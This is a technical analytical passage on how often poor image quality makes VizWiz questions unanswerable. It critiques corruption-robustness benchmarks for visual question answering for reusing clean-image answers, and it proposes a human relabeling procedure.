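A question was twice as likely as average to be unanswerable if its image was unrecognizable, yet seven in ten unanswerable questions had an image that people could describe. A table of all four combinations of answerability and recognizability makes these figures easier to reconcile.

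### The two-by-two table

The share of questions with both problems can be calculated in two ways:

$$0.148 \times 0.587 = 0.0869, \qquad 0.287 \times 0.302 = 0.0867.$$

Both round to 8.7%. Chiu and colleagues also mention 8.7% in passing when describing a model trained to treat every image with an answerable question as recognizable. Subtraction gives the other three cells.

| | Unanswerable question | Answerable question | Total |
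|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognizable image | 8.7% | 6.1% | 14.8% |
| Recognizable image | 20.0% | 65.2% | 85.2% |
| Total | 28.7% | 71.3% | 100% |

The 6.1%, 20.0% and 65.2% are calculated from rounded figures, so they could be off by about a tenth of a percentage point. They also assume that the 14.8% holds for photographs with a question, although Chiu and colleagues first report it for all 39,181 images, 17% of which have no question. The assumption is safe because the other three percentages imply the same rate for photographs with questions ($0.287 \times 0.302 / 0.587 \approx 14.8\%$).

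The table gives the rate of unanswerable questions among recognizable images, which the paper's text does not report. Write $N$ for an unanswerable question and, as before, $U$ for an unrecognizable image:

$$P(N \mid \text{not } U) = \frac{P(N) - P(N \text{ and } U)}{1 - P(U)} = \frac{0.287 - 0.087}{0.852} \approx 0.235.$$

23.5% of questions about recognizable images were unanswerable, compared with 58.7% of questions about unrecognizable ones, a gap of 35.2 percentage points. Only 14.8% of images were unrecognizable, so the extra unanswerable questions make up $0.352 \times 0.148$, or 5.2%, of all questions.

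Out of 1,000 questions, 148 had an unrecognizable image, and 87 of those were unanswerable. At the rate for questions with recognizable images, about 35 of the 148 would have been unanswerable anyway. The excess of 52 makes up 18% of the 287 unanswerable questions. Concluding that poor quality caused this excess by removing answers requires assuming that the 148 photographs differed from the rest only in quality.

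### Answerable questions about unrecognizable images

People could answer 41% of the questions about unrecognizable images (6.1 out of 14.8). This is too many to put down to stray errors.

Some questions can be answered from a picture that shows very little. Brady and colleagues list the question "Is a light on in this room?", which someone could answer from a photograph with no discernible objects. Color questions are similar, since a worker who could not describe a green smear could still say that it was green.

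To find out how common such questions are, we need to know which skills each question requires. *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) labels these skills for 22,204 answerable VizWiz questions. Five workers saw each photograph with its question and ten answers, and ticked the skills needed to answer. A skill counted if at least three workers ticked it. The researchers did the same for 5,034 questions from VQA 2.0, a widely used dataset that pairs photographs from the web with questions by crowd workers.

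| Skill needed | VizWiz | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 93.25% | 97.91% |
| Text recognition | 45.33% | 5.72% |
| Color recognition | 22.06% | 16.7% |
| Counting | 1.49% | 16.56% |

Color questions can account for only part of the 6.1%. Suppose that 22% of all VizWiz questions needed color recognition, and that their images were unrecognizable as often as those of other questions. Then 3.3% of all questions would need color recognition and have an unrecognizable image ($0.22 \times 0.148$). Even if people could answer every one of these questions, they would make up only about half of the 6.1%.

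The skill labels suggest that some images labeled "unrecognizable" did have recognizable content. Questions about unrecognizable images are 8.6% of all answerable questions (6.1 out of 71.3), but only 6.75% of answerable questions did not need object recognition. Even if all of that 6.75% had unrecognizable images, which is very unlikely, some questions about unrecognizable images would still have required people to recognize an object. The margin is small, and the two papers may not cover exactly the same questions. But questions that don't need object recognition must often come with ordinary pictures too, so the real number of such cases is probably much larger.

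The most likely reason is the low threshold for images. For 5.9% of all images, exactly two workers pressed the button and the other three wrote a description. That is nearly as many images as in the whole 6.1% cell. Nobody has shown that they are the same images, but these borderline images are probably common in that cell.

The question can also help the worker find the answer. A user who asks whether this is a diet Pepsi or a regular one tells the worker to look for a soda can, while a worker writing a caption has only the blurred image. Some of the answers must also be guesses, which count as answers even when they are wrong. By these labels, 6.1% is therefore an upper limit on how many answers remained visible in unrecognizable images.

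### Unanswerable questions about recognizable images

The larger mismatch is the 20.0% of questions that people could not answer even though the image was recognizable. Chiu and colleagues put all of these in one class, for recognizable images that lack the content of interest. Their model's other two classes are answerable questions and unrecognizable images.

That leaves no class for a photograph of a recognizable milk carton whose date is too blurred to read. Chiu and colleagues' scheme would put this photograph in the class for missing content, even though the date is in the picture. The photographer needs to hold the phone still, and advice to point it somewhere else would make things worse.

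Such cases are probably common, judging by the skills that questions needed. The most common combination in VizWiz was object recognition with text recognition, at 40.53% of answerable questions. Object recognition alone accounted for 32.25%, and object recognition with color recognition for 18.06%. Questions in the largest group require reading text as well as identifying the object, and small print usually becomes illegible well before the shape of a carton becomes unrecognizable.

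Zeng and colleagues cannot confirm this directly because they excluded unanswerable questions, reasoning that nobody can know what skills those required. Their percentages therefore describe only questions that people could answer. If poor image quality obscures text more often than shape or color, text questions are overrepresented among the excluded questions, and users asked about text more than 45% of the time.

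Questions require reading text about eight times as often in VizWiz as in VQA 2.0. The same blur would therefore probably remove far fewer answers from a benchmark built on VQA 2.0, which matters when applying VizWiz rates to corrupted images.

Poor image quality accounts for only part of the 20.0%. Some of these photographs are sharp pictures of the wrong side of a package. In other cases the recording of the question failed. About 16% of the questions in Brady and colleagues' sample had audio trouble, such as a recording that started late or stopped early, and a later filter removed only the very short ones. The answerability and recognizability labels alone are not enough to divide the 20.0% among blurred details, missing content and bad questions.

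### Broader measures of poor quality

In two other labeling efforts, workers saw the question when they judged image quality. Their votes can therefore reflect problems such as an unreadable date on a recognizable carton, and both efforts produced much higher figures.

In Gurari and colleagues' data, at least two people replied "unsuitable image" for 28% of images. The share of unanswerable questions was nearly identical, at 28.63%, but this is a coincidence. A photograph of a carton counts toward the 28% if two people couldn't read the date, even if the other eight could and the question was therefore answerable. A sharp photograph of the wrong side counts only toward the 28.63% if everyone replied "unanswerable".

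Raising the threshold to five "unsuitable image" replies would give a much better estimate of how often poor image quality removed the answer. Gurari and colleagues do not report the count at that threshold, but anyone with the version 1.0 answers could compute it in a few minutes.

The other figure comes from Bhattacharya and colleagues, who collected reasons why answers to the same question differ. At least two of five workers blamed a low-quality image for 23.8% of VizWiz questions, compared with 2.6% for VQA 2.0. A low rate is expected for VQA 2.0 because its photographs came from the web and the people who wrote the questions could see them. It is also reassuring, since it suggests that workers did not tick the box out of habit. Still, a benchmark builder who starts from photographs like these should expect a few to be poor before any corruption is applied.

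The 23.8% leaves out the roughly 1,250 questions in the 2018 release that had ten identical answers. Including them would change the rate only slightly, to 23% if none had a quality problem or 27% if all did.

A bigger difficulty is that poor image quality can make people disagree without removing the answer. When six people read a date and four decline, low quality may well explain the difference, but the date is still readable.

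Bhattacharya and colleagues' scores for how strongly one reason goes with another make it possible to narrow this down, because a missing answer was also among the reasons. The formula for the scores is

$$c(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{1 - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

For VizWiz, $c$ is 0.44 from low quality to a missing answer and 0.33 in the other direction. Combining these values with the 23.8% gives about 32% of questions with the label for a missing answer and about 14% with both labels. The 32% can be checked against the paper's test of random guessing, because a random guesser's precision roughly equals how common a label is. For missing answers, that precision was 33.7%.

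The 14% is perhaps the closest of these figures to how often poor image quality removes the answer, but it is flawed because the definition of a missing answer began with the words "good image". A worker who followed that definition exactly would never have ticked both reasons for the same question. The overlap comes from workers who disagreed with each other or read the definition loosely. A completely black photograph could have only the low-quality label, even though poor quality had removed the answer entirely.

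Bhattacharya and colleagues also give low-quality images a "clarity" of 56%, which they define as the share of questions with that reason that have no other. This implies that poor quality was the only problem in 13% of all questions, but that figure is unreliable. For every reason in both datasets, the clarity score is exactly 100 minus the largest co-occurrence score in the same row, which would be very unlikely if clarity were a separate count of questions.

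| Estimate | What it counts | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | Unanswerable questions about unrecognizable images, beyond the number expected at the rate for recognizable images | 2 of 5 for the image, 5 of 10 for the question |
| 8.7% | All unanswerable questions about unrecognizable images | 2 of 5 for the image, 5 of 10 for the question |
| About 14% | Questions with both low quality and a missing answer among the reasons for differing answers | 2 of 5 for each reason |
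| 23.8% | Questions with low quality among the reasons for differing answers | 2 of 5 |
| 28% | Images that drew the reply "unsuitable image" | 2 of 10 |

The estimates range from about 5% to 28% mostly because they count different things. The 5.2% and 8.7% figures leave out every recognizable photograph with an unreadable detail, while the 23.8% and 28% figures include many questions that most people could answer. A fair guess seems to be that poor quality removed the answer from 10% to 15% of VizWiz photographs, but the count of "unsuitable image" replies at the higher threshold could easily prove it wrong.

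### Why the gap may not be the effect of quality

None of these figures comes from comparing a bad photograph with a good one of the same scene. The 5.2% assumes that the unrecognizable photographs would otherwise have been like the recognizable ones, and there are reasons to doubt that assumption.

A user who sends an unrecognizable photograph may also have pointed the phone in the wrong direction, or pressed the button by accident and asked no sensible question. A sharper photograph would not have made those questions answerable. If sharp versions of the unrecognizable photographs still left 40% of their questions unanswerable, instead of 23.5%, the excess would shrink from 5.2% to 2.8% of all questions. If sharp versions made all of their questions answerable, the excess would grow to 8.7%. VizWiz has no data that would help decide between these cases.

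The 23.5% rate for recognizable images, the comparison group, already includes answers lost to blur, because a carton with an unreadable date counts as recognizable. The 5.2% is therefore an estimate of what would change if unrecognizable photographs were as good as the average recognizable one, which is still not very good. Replacing every photograph with a sharp, well-lit one would presumably save more answers.

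The two-vote threshold also distorts the 58.7%. Images with exactly two votes make up 40% of the unrecognizable group. If they were really no worse than recognizable images and had the same 23.5% rate of unanswerable questions, the images with three or more votes would need a rate of about 82% for the whole group to average 58.7%. Their gap from recognizable images would be 59 points instead of 35. The 5.2% would stay the same because the larger gap would apply to fewer images.

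The supposition is extreme, but it shows why 58.7% is a poor estimate of how often severe degradation makes a question unanswerable. The rate could be much higher among images that nearly everyone found unrecognizable. Chiu and colleagues' data would allow a separate rate for each number of votes, which would be more useful than a single average for deciding how much corruption is too much.

The 35-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance. Roughly 4,800 of the unrecognizable images have a question, so the sampling error of the 58.7% is less than one percentage point. Repeated attempts by the same user would increase that error only somewhat.

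### Which photographs reached the dataset

Gurari and colleagues report removing 14,796 of the 48,169 questions that users agreed to share, or about 31%. About half of the removals, 7,477, were entries with a missing or one-word question. Crowd workers flagged another 4,626 entries for private content, and two of the researchers removed 2,693 more after a closer look. These removals would leave 33,373 entries, but the release has 31,173, and Gurari and colleagues do not explain the difference of 2,200.

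Removing the 578 suspicious low-quality pictures had at most a limited effect. Even if all 578 had been unrecognizable and paired with unanswerable questions, putting them back would raise the share of questions with both problems from 8.7% to 10.4%.

The other privacy removals probably had the opposite effect. A reviewer generally must be able to read a name or an address to flag it, so most of these 6,741 pictures must have been fairly legible. If all of them had been recognizable and their questions answerable, putting only these back would lower the 8.7% to 7.2%. The two effects partly cancel, and the privacy filter is unlikely to have changed the figure by more than one or two percentage points.

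Removing images of mail, prescriptions and bank statements may have had more influence on what the questions were about. Questions about text, which are the most vulnerable to blur, are probably rarer in the released dataset than they were in daily use.

Brady and colleagues' sample predates the privacy filter, so it offers a rough check on the released images. They found 7% of the photographs too dark, blurry or out of focus to analyze. That falls between the 8.9% of released images for which at least three of five workers pressed the button and the 5.3% for which at least four did. The 7% is one researcher's judgment, and a second rater who classified the subjects of 50 of the photographs agreed only moderately. Still, the comparison shows no sign that the released images are much better or worse than what users actually sent.

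Brady and colleagues followed 100 new users and found that 27 of them had trouble with their first question, usually because the recording contained no usable question. Two thirds of those 27 never came back after the first day, compared with 45% of all 100. Users who came back asked about 15 questions each, and those who did not asked fewer than three, so most of the photographs came from people for whom the application worked well. This probably had only a limited effect on image quality, because the trouble was mostly with the sound, and the pictures sent with first questions scored slightly higher than the general sample, 3.65 against 3.41 on the five-point scale.

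The age of the photographs is harder to correct for. Users took them with phones from the early 2010s. Phone cameras now take much better pictures in dim rooms and with unsteady hands, so blur and darkness would probably remove fewer answers today. Better cameras help less with bad framing, which was already the most common flaw, because users cannot see that the date they are asking about is outside the frame.

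## What synthetic corruption benchmarks assume about the answer

Synthetic corruption benchmarks have a clean version of each corrupted photograph, which VizWiz lacks, but they score models on the corrupted version against answers collected for the clean one. How much this distorts the results depends on which corruptions and questions a benchmark uses, and on which scores its users compare.

### The Visual Robustness Benchmark

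*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* uses 3,000 images and about 16,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2, the dataset of web photographs that Zeng and colleagues compared with VizWiz. Its 14 corruption functions are four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur (defocus and zoom), snow, changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, elastic warping, splatter, pixelation and JPEG compression. It applies each function at five severity levels, which produces 70 corrupted versions of each image, or 210,000 images in total.

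Each VQAv2 question comes with answers from ten people who saw the clean image. A model gets full credit for an answer that at least three of them gave, and partial credit for one or two matches:

$$\text{credit} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of matching answers}}{3},\ 1\right).$$

The same ten answers and the same rule apply to every corrupted copy. The framework has modules for corrupting images, running models, computing scores and drawing charts, but none for asking people what they can still see.

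Five of the six models lost between 8% and 10% of their clean accuracy, averaged over all corruptions and levels. The sixth, PNP, which combines separate captioning and question-answering programs, lost 31%. Its score fell from 0.648 on clean images to 0.460 when only the brightness changed. This can't be because the answers were no longer visible, since LLaVA-13B fell only from 0.798 to 0.782 on the same images. The cause must be PNP itself or how the researchers obtained its clean score.

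Differences between corruptions are harder to interpret. Shot noise, a kind of graininess, lowered accuracy by 23.6% and zoom blur by 22.1%, compared with 6.6% for brightness, and the paper concludes that the first two are the strongest corruptions. The scores could mean either that these two make it hardest for models to find answers that are still visible, or that they erase the most answers.

The severity settings come partly from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made to test image classifiers by corrupting 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A classifier only has to choose one of 1,000 object labels for each picture, and a bus remains recognizable through a lot of noise. Researchers in visual question answering adopted the five-level scale but ask about other things, such as the number on the front of the bus. A severity level that is reasonable for recognizing a bus may be far too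 strong for reading its number. In VizWiz, too, an image can be recognizable when the question about it is unanswerable.

### What later benchmarks checked

Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 all reuse the clean images' answers for the corrupted images, and none of the papers describes people answering the questions from the corrupted images. The benchmarks select their questions differently, which affects how many questions are likely to become unanswerable once the images are corrupted.

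Sui and colleagues write that people can often still recognize and reason about a degraded scene, citing two papers on image classification. This is plausible, but "often" is a weak basis for an answer key, especially for the questions in their benchmark, BENCH-C. They began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and had three small models answer each one at all five levels of every corruption. For each model and corruption, they measured how scattered the answers were:

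$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five levels at which the model chose option $k$. They kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models showed some scatter, then chose 849 by combining scatter with a measure of variety.

Suppose a question with four options depends on small print that is legible only at levels 1 and 2. A model might answer A, A and then guess B, C, B, which gives $G = 0.85$. If the model correctly answers a question about a color that stays visible at every level, that question gets $G = 0$. The filter would discard the color question and favor the small-print question, even though the print is illegible at three levels. A model's answers can also vary because the model is weak.

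Sui and colleagues checked whether the selection depended on any one of the small models. When they left out each model in turn and repeated the whole procedure, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions remained. This is reassuring about the choice of models, but it doesn't show whether corruption removed the answers from the images, since all three models would fail to read the same small print.

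The Robustness Alignment Score also takes confidence into account, comparing it with correctness before and after corruption. A model that gave the right option 90% confidence on the clean image scores −0.8 if it gives a wrong option 90% after corruption. If it instead spreads its confidence evenly over four options and the option counted as its answer is wrong, it scores only −0.15. This is fairer than plain accuracy, because an even spread is the best a model can do when corruption has removed the information needed to answer. Oddly, the same even spread scores −0.65 if the option counted as its answer happens to be right, because the formula penalizes low confidence in a correct answer.

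*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tests seven models on chemistry and mathematics questions. It blurs the images, lowers their contrast, rotates them by up to 20 degrees and crops away up to 80% of the picture. Answers inherited from the original images are most doubtful after cropping, because a model might recover something from blurred pixels but not from deleted ones.

Rehman and Shafique's case study uses a question about the relative acid strengths of four molecules in a drawing. The model picks the correct option, B, with 60% of the picture removed, but switches to D at 80%, when parts of the molecules are missing. They record a "molecule/bond interpretation failure" and remark that the model kept reasoning without recognizing that information was missing. That criticism is fair, but their scoring would also have marked the model wrong if it had replied that the molecules were cut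 off.

There are other cases like this. Rehman and Shafique sort 26,134 failures on cropped images by cause. They attribute 3,400 to the loss of option labels, such as the letter next to a drawing, and 1,100 to missing context. Together these make up 17% of the failures, and by the researchers' description, cropping had often removed information the model needed. The share of failures with this problem could be higher, because those caused by missing parts of a molecule are counted in a separate category.

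One of their three datasets has the opposite problem, in that models answer too few questions correctly on clean images for corruption to lower their accuracy much. The clean accuracies on the chemistry exam questions are all multiples of 1/46, so the set probably has 46 questions, of which the best models answered ten correctly. One of those models, InternVL2.5-8B, scored slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones (23.2% against 21.7%), but such differences are weak evidence about robustness.

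*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) selected items in the opposite way. It compared a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on 100 items that both models had answered correctly on clean images. A single mild blur, roughly level 2 on the ImageNet-C scale, lowered both models' accuracy from 100% to 97%.

Erol's statistical test shows that each model failed on three items that the other still got right. Every blurred item was therefore answered correctly by at least one model, so the blur probably made few questions, if any, unanswerable. This evidence is indirect, because a model can be right by luck.

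Erol acknowledges that the selection may favor simple images. The items came from VQAv2 and a captioning dataset, and the scoring was lenient, since a caption counted as correct if it shared one content word with the reference. If Erol drew the 100 items at random from everything both models got right, about 70 were captions. The mild result is therefore weak evidence about whether a blurred date stamp can still be read.

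*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) is the only paper here in which researchers removed a severity level because of what they saw, though it studies a different problem. It tests ways to remove a concept from a vision model's internal representation of an image, and treats ImageNet-C corruptions as concepts to remove. It leaves out level 5 because the damage "often obscures the target object" and makes classification impractical.

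This informal check is useful evidence that the highest level, level 5, can degrade an image too much even for naming an object, the task the scale was made for. We can't tell how often this happens, because Zaigrajew and colleagues report no annotators and no rates. The check also doesn't show that questions about finer detail remain answerable at level 4. Dropping level 5 altogether would be wasteful in visual question answering, because some questions, such as what color a wall is, can probably still be answered at that level.

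### Corruption menus and real flaws

The corruptions in these benchmarks overlap only partly with the flaws that annotators found in VizWiz photographs.

| Flaw in VizWiz photographs | Closest synthetic corruption | What the synthetic version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | Cropping, in BRUCE only | A photographer who missed the detail in question |
| Blur | Defocus, zoom and Gaussian blur | The other flaws that often come with it |
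| Rotation | Tilts of 5 to 20 degrees, in BRUCE only | Sideways and upside-down pictures |
| Too dark or too bright | Changes in brightness and contrast | A flash spot in a dark room |
| Obstruction | Splatter, at best | A finger over the lens |
| Several flaws at once | None | Mixtures such as blur with bad framing |
| None on the annotators' list | Noise, snow, pixelation, JPEG compression | – |

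Synthetic benchmarks have reasonable counterparts to the blur and bad exposure in VizWiz. The Visual Robustness Benchmark and BENCH-C both omit bad framing, the dataset's most common flaw. BRUCE includes it through center crops and crops from one side. A center crop keeps the middle of the picture, where a sighted photographer usually puts the subject. The crops from one side are probably closer to a blind photographer's mistakes, which are more likely to cut off the subject.

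Obstruction has no close counterpart among the synthetic corruptions. Splatter covers parts of the image, but a finger can hide a large connected area and leave the rest sharp. A program could easily paste a dark shape over part of a picture, so the gap seems to come more from following ImageNet-C's list of corruptions than from technical difficulty.

The scoring makes the mismatch worse. The Visual Robustness Benchmark averages all 14 corruptions equally, although in theory it gives each one a probability of occurring in real life. Only four of them (the two blurs, brightness and contrast) closely resemble a flaw on the VizWiz list, so the other ten make up most of a model's average. Four of those ten are types of noise, and none of the 14 tests framing.

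Noise and snow are still useful tests. Driving systems have to work in snow, and photographs taken in dim rooms are often grainy, although the VizWiz annotators had no label for grain. But a high average score across these corruptions is weak evidence that a model will perform well on blind users' photographs.

### What real flaws do to image classifiers

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, used VizWiz photographs to test image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They kept images for which at least two of the five captions written by sighted workers named one of their chosen ImageNet categories. Three new workers then marked which objects they could see, and a label counted if two agreed. The resulting dataset, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 images and 200 categories.

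People identified every object in this dataset from the flawed photograph itself, so no answers are carried over from a clean version. When a classifier misses a lamp in a blurred picture, at least two people have seen that lamp in the same picture. However, the dataset leaves out the worst photographs because nobody could name anything in them. Only 4.0% of its images with quality labels are too dark, compared with 5.6% in the full collection.

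Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers, 60 of which had special training for robustness, and found that they struggled on images with quality flaws. The comparison with clean images probably understates the problem because the two groups overlap, which pulls their averages together. Of the 7,147 images with quality labels, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so the two-vote rule puts at least 1,995 images in both groups.

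*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The test images came from VizWiz-Classification and ORBIT, a set of videos that 67 blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings. CLIP's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on these images than on two collections of web images. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

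Image quality explains only part of the gap. On ORBIT videos that show an object alone, CLIP recognized everyday objects 58.9% of the time but objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes, only 41.8%. That difference can't explain the poor results on VizWiz-Classification, whose categories include no such objects. Massiceti and colleagues estimated the effect of each quality flaw with the other characteristics held constant, and found CLIP particularly sensitive to occlusion and bad lighting.

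These main findings do not settle whether robustness to synthetic corruption predicts robustness to real flaws. All 100 classifiers could struggle on flawed photographs whether or not the best performers on ImageNet-C struggle least. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also ran their models on ImageNet-C, so a direct comparison is possible, but it would have to account for general ability, because a better classifier tends to score higher on everything. Following earlier work, they call a model robust only if its accuracy is higher than the overall trend would predict.

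The order of difficulty may not carry over from synthetic corruptions to real photographs. Brightness was the mildest of the 14 corruptions in the Visual Robustness Benchmark, yet lighting was one of CLIP's two main weaknesses on real photographs. The other was occlusion, which synthetic benchmarks barely cover. People also had trouble with dark and obstructed photographs, which were the most likely of the VizWiz photographs with a named flaw to be unrecognizable. The models and tasks differ, so this evidence is only suggestive, but a model unaffected by artificial brightening may still struggle with a real photograph taken in the dark.

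### When inherited answers are good enough

The case for inherited answers is mostly practical. The Visual Robustness Benchmark has about 16,000 questions, each with 70 corrupted versions of its image, for a total of about 1.12 million image-question pairs. Collecting ten human answers per pair would mean about 11.2 million answers, roughly 36 times as many as in the 2018 VizWiz release. A program produces the corrupted images at almost no cost, and another team can rebuild them exactly.

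There is also a better argument. Every model faces the same lost answers, so they may act as a shared handicap that leaves comparisons between models intact. This can be tested with a little algebra. Let $\lambda$ be the share of questions whose answers are lost. On the corrupted images, let $s$ be a model's accuracy on questions with surviving answers and $g$ its accuracy on questions with lost answers, where it can only guess. Its overall accuracy is $(1-\lambda)s + \lambda g$, and the difference between models $X$ and $Y$ is

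$$(1-\lambda)(s_X - s_Y) + \lambda(g_X - g_Y).$$

If both models guess equally well, the second term is zero. The model that is more accurate on questions whose answers survive the corruption then scores higher overall, and the questions whose answers are lost only shrink its lead. The defense therefore works for ranking such models by their accuracy on corrupted images.

That condition can easily fail. Suppose corruption removes the information needed to answer 20% of the questions, and each question has four options. Model Y always picks an option and is right on a quarter of those questions, which adds 5 points to its overall score. Model X says it can't tell and scores zero on them. X then needs a lead of more than 6.25 points on the remaining questions to rank above Y. The ranking would favor Y, the less careful model, even if it were somewhat worse at reading corrupted images. Scores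 on the unanswerable questions can also differ among models that never decline, because some are better at guessing from the wording of a question.

The defense fails more badly when robustness is measured, as it usually is, by the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy. Suppose model X answers 80% of clean questions correctly and model Y answers 60%, and these rates also hold for the questions whose answers will be lost. Corruption removes the answers to 20% of the questions and does no other harm, and both models guess right on a fifth of those. X drops by $0.2 \times (80 - 20) = 12$ points and Y by $0.2 \times (60 - 20) = 8$. X looks less robust only because it had more correct answers to lose. Dividing each drop by clean accuracy reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the relative drops are 15% and 13%.

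In the BENCH-C results, models with higher clean accuracy tend to lose more accuracy when images are corrupted. Across the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested, the correlation between clean accuracy and the size of the drop is 0.88. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest clean accuracy (66.7%) and the largest drop (11.5 points), but it also has the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Anyone using these figures to choose a model for bad photographs should presumably pick it, although a ranking by drop would put it last.

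A straight line fitted to the 13 models gives an accuracy drop of about 0.22 times clean accuracy, minus 4 points. We would expect this if corruption removed 22% of the answers, did no other harm, and left every model guessing right 19% of the time on the lost ones. We would also expect it if every answer remained in the images but corruption reduced each model to guessing at the same rate on 22% of the questions, so model scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

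The ranking by corrupted accuracy is more stable. Only three of the 78 pairs of models change order between clean and corrupted images. A few lost answers would probably not reorder models separated by larger gaps, but they could reorder close pairs such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-VL2, which are 0.2 points apart on corrupted images.

The shared handicap doesn't make comparisons between corruptions fair, because different corruptions can remove different shares of the answers. Showing that shot noise is harder on models than brightness requires knowing how many answers each one removed. So does identifying the severity level at which a model starts to fail.

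## Relabeling a corrupted benchmark with human annotators

To learn how many questions a corruption makes unanswerable, a benchmark builder has to show people the corrupted images and ask them the questions. VizWiz annotators did a very similar task with naturally flawed photographs. The procedure proposed here is not an established method. Researchers have tried most of its steps, but in separate projects and mostly on other tasks.

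### The procedure

1. Show annotators the clean images and keep only the image-question pairs that they can answer.
2. Corrupt the images, and treat each combination of corruption, severity level and question type as a cell with its own sample of pairs.
3. Show each annotator only one version of any image.
4. Ask for a short answer or one of two refusals, "the image quality is too poor" or "the answer is not in the picture". Tell annotators to refuse rather than guess.
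5. Have other annotators, who do not see the questions, mark the flaws in a sample of the corrupted images.
6. Fix the vote threshold and the rules for matching answers before collecting any votes.
7. Report the share of surviving answers in each cell.

The rule about versions has to apply to images, not to image-question pairs. *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) gives an average of 5.4 questions per image for the enlarged VQA dataset. An annotator who reads a street sign in a clean picture for one question will remember it when a blurred copy appears with another question.

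With five annotators, a sensible default is that an answer survives if at least three of them give it. The answer is lost if at least three refuse or at least three agree on a different answer, as they might when a color shift turns a red shirt orange. The remaining copies, such as one with two correct answers, two refusals and one wrong answer, are disputed and should have their own column in the results. The builder may want a lower threshold for answers that are nearly impossible to guess, such as serial numbers.

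When Gurari and colleagues compared the ten answers to each VizWiz question as exact strings, more than three people agreed on the most popular answer for only 72.83% of questions, so a builder who requires three identical strings out of five will discard many valid pairs at the first step. Recorded answers can also leave out detail. *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2022) shows a package for which the most common answer was "pasta", although the flavor was "Creamy Tomato Basil Penne". If "pasta" is the recorded answer, people will still be able to give it when blur makes the flavor illegible.

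For corruption $A$ at severity $s$ and question type $t$, let $n_t$ be the number of pairs, $v_i$ the number of annotators who give the correct answer for pair $i$, and $k$ the threshold. The share of surviving answers is

$$S_{A,s,t} = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \mathbf{1}[v_i(A,s) \ge k].$$

The flaw labels are used to compare the severity levels with real photographs. If hardly anyone ticks "blur" at level 1, that level is milder than the blur people noticed in VizWiz. Different annotators should label the flaws and answer the questions, because someone who has just failed to read a date is more likely to call the picture blurred.

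### Two datasets that people relabeled

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, came closest to this procedure. Their test, SCEval, has 273 multiple-choice items that combine text, sound, and a picture or video. They applied 14 corruptions at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. At least two professional annotators judged whether each corrupted picture, video or sound clip was still interpretable, and the team rejected about a fifth of the 19,944 versions. The rejection rates for six of the seven visual corruptions were:

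| Corruption | Severity 10 | Severity 30 | Severity 50 | Severity 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 7.8% | 32.7% | 64.9% | 82.7% |
| Darkening | 3.2% | 7.2% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Motion blur | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Defocus blur | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| Overexposure | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Noise | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

At severity 70, annotators rejected 2.4% of the noisy versions and 82.7% of the occluded ones. A benchmark that averages the two at this severity therefore combines a nearly intact set of questions with one that has lost most of its questions.

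An interpretable picture may no longer show the answer, so Kang and colleagues ran a second check on a sample of the conditions that hurt model performance most. Annotators answered from the corrupted version without knowing the correct answer. After committing to a reply, they saw the correct answer and judged whether it was still defensible. No annotator saw two versions of the same item.

People scored 96.7% on the clean items and 87.3% under the worst visual corruption, evidently heavy noise. They judged the correct answer still defensible for 92.4% of the noisy items. In the first check, annotators had found almost all the noisy versions interpretable, so the answer was missing more often than that check suggested. In VizWiz, too, people can recognize some images without being able to answer the questions about them.

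Hindsight probably explains part of the five-point gap between 87.3% and 92.4%, because someone who already knows the answer can find support for it in a noisy picture. The locked reply is the better measure of survival, although it includes some lucky guesses on multiple-choice items.

On the items whose answers people judged defensible, the models' accuracy fell by 10.97 points under the worst visual corruption, while people's fell by 2.20. Most of the models' decline in this case therefore can't be explained by the corruption making questions unanswerable. The comparison favors people a little, because human judgments decided which items stayed in, but the gap is large. Kang and colleagues checked only five corrupted conditions this way, and only one of them damaged the picture alone. They do not report the share of items whose answers stayed defensible at each severity level or for each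 question type.

In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had people relabel far more items, about 10,000, to train and test models that abstain. They started with VQAv2 and altered either the question or the image in one of five ways. They changed questions by negating them or by replacing a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel". They changed images by swapping in a similar image without the relevant object, blacking out that object, or covering it with a patch from elsewhere in the picture. They did not use blur, noise or darkening.

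More than 4,000 workers labeled the items. At least three judged each item, and the majority decided whether its question was answerable. Workers who judged a question unanswerable also gave a reason and chose a suitable reply, such as "I don't know". Those who judged it answerable chose among the original answer, an answer from the BLIP model, and a random answer to the same type of question. All workers rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

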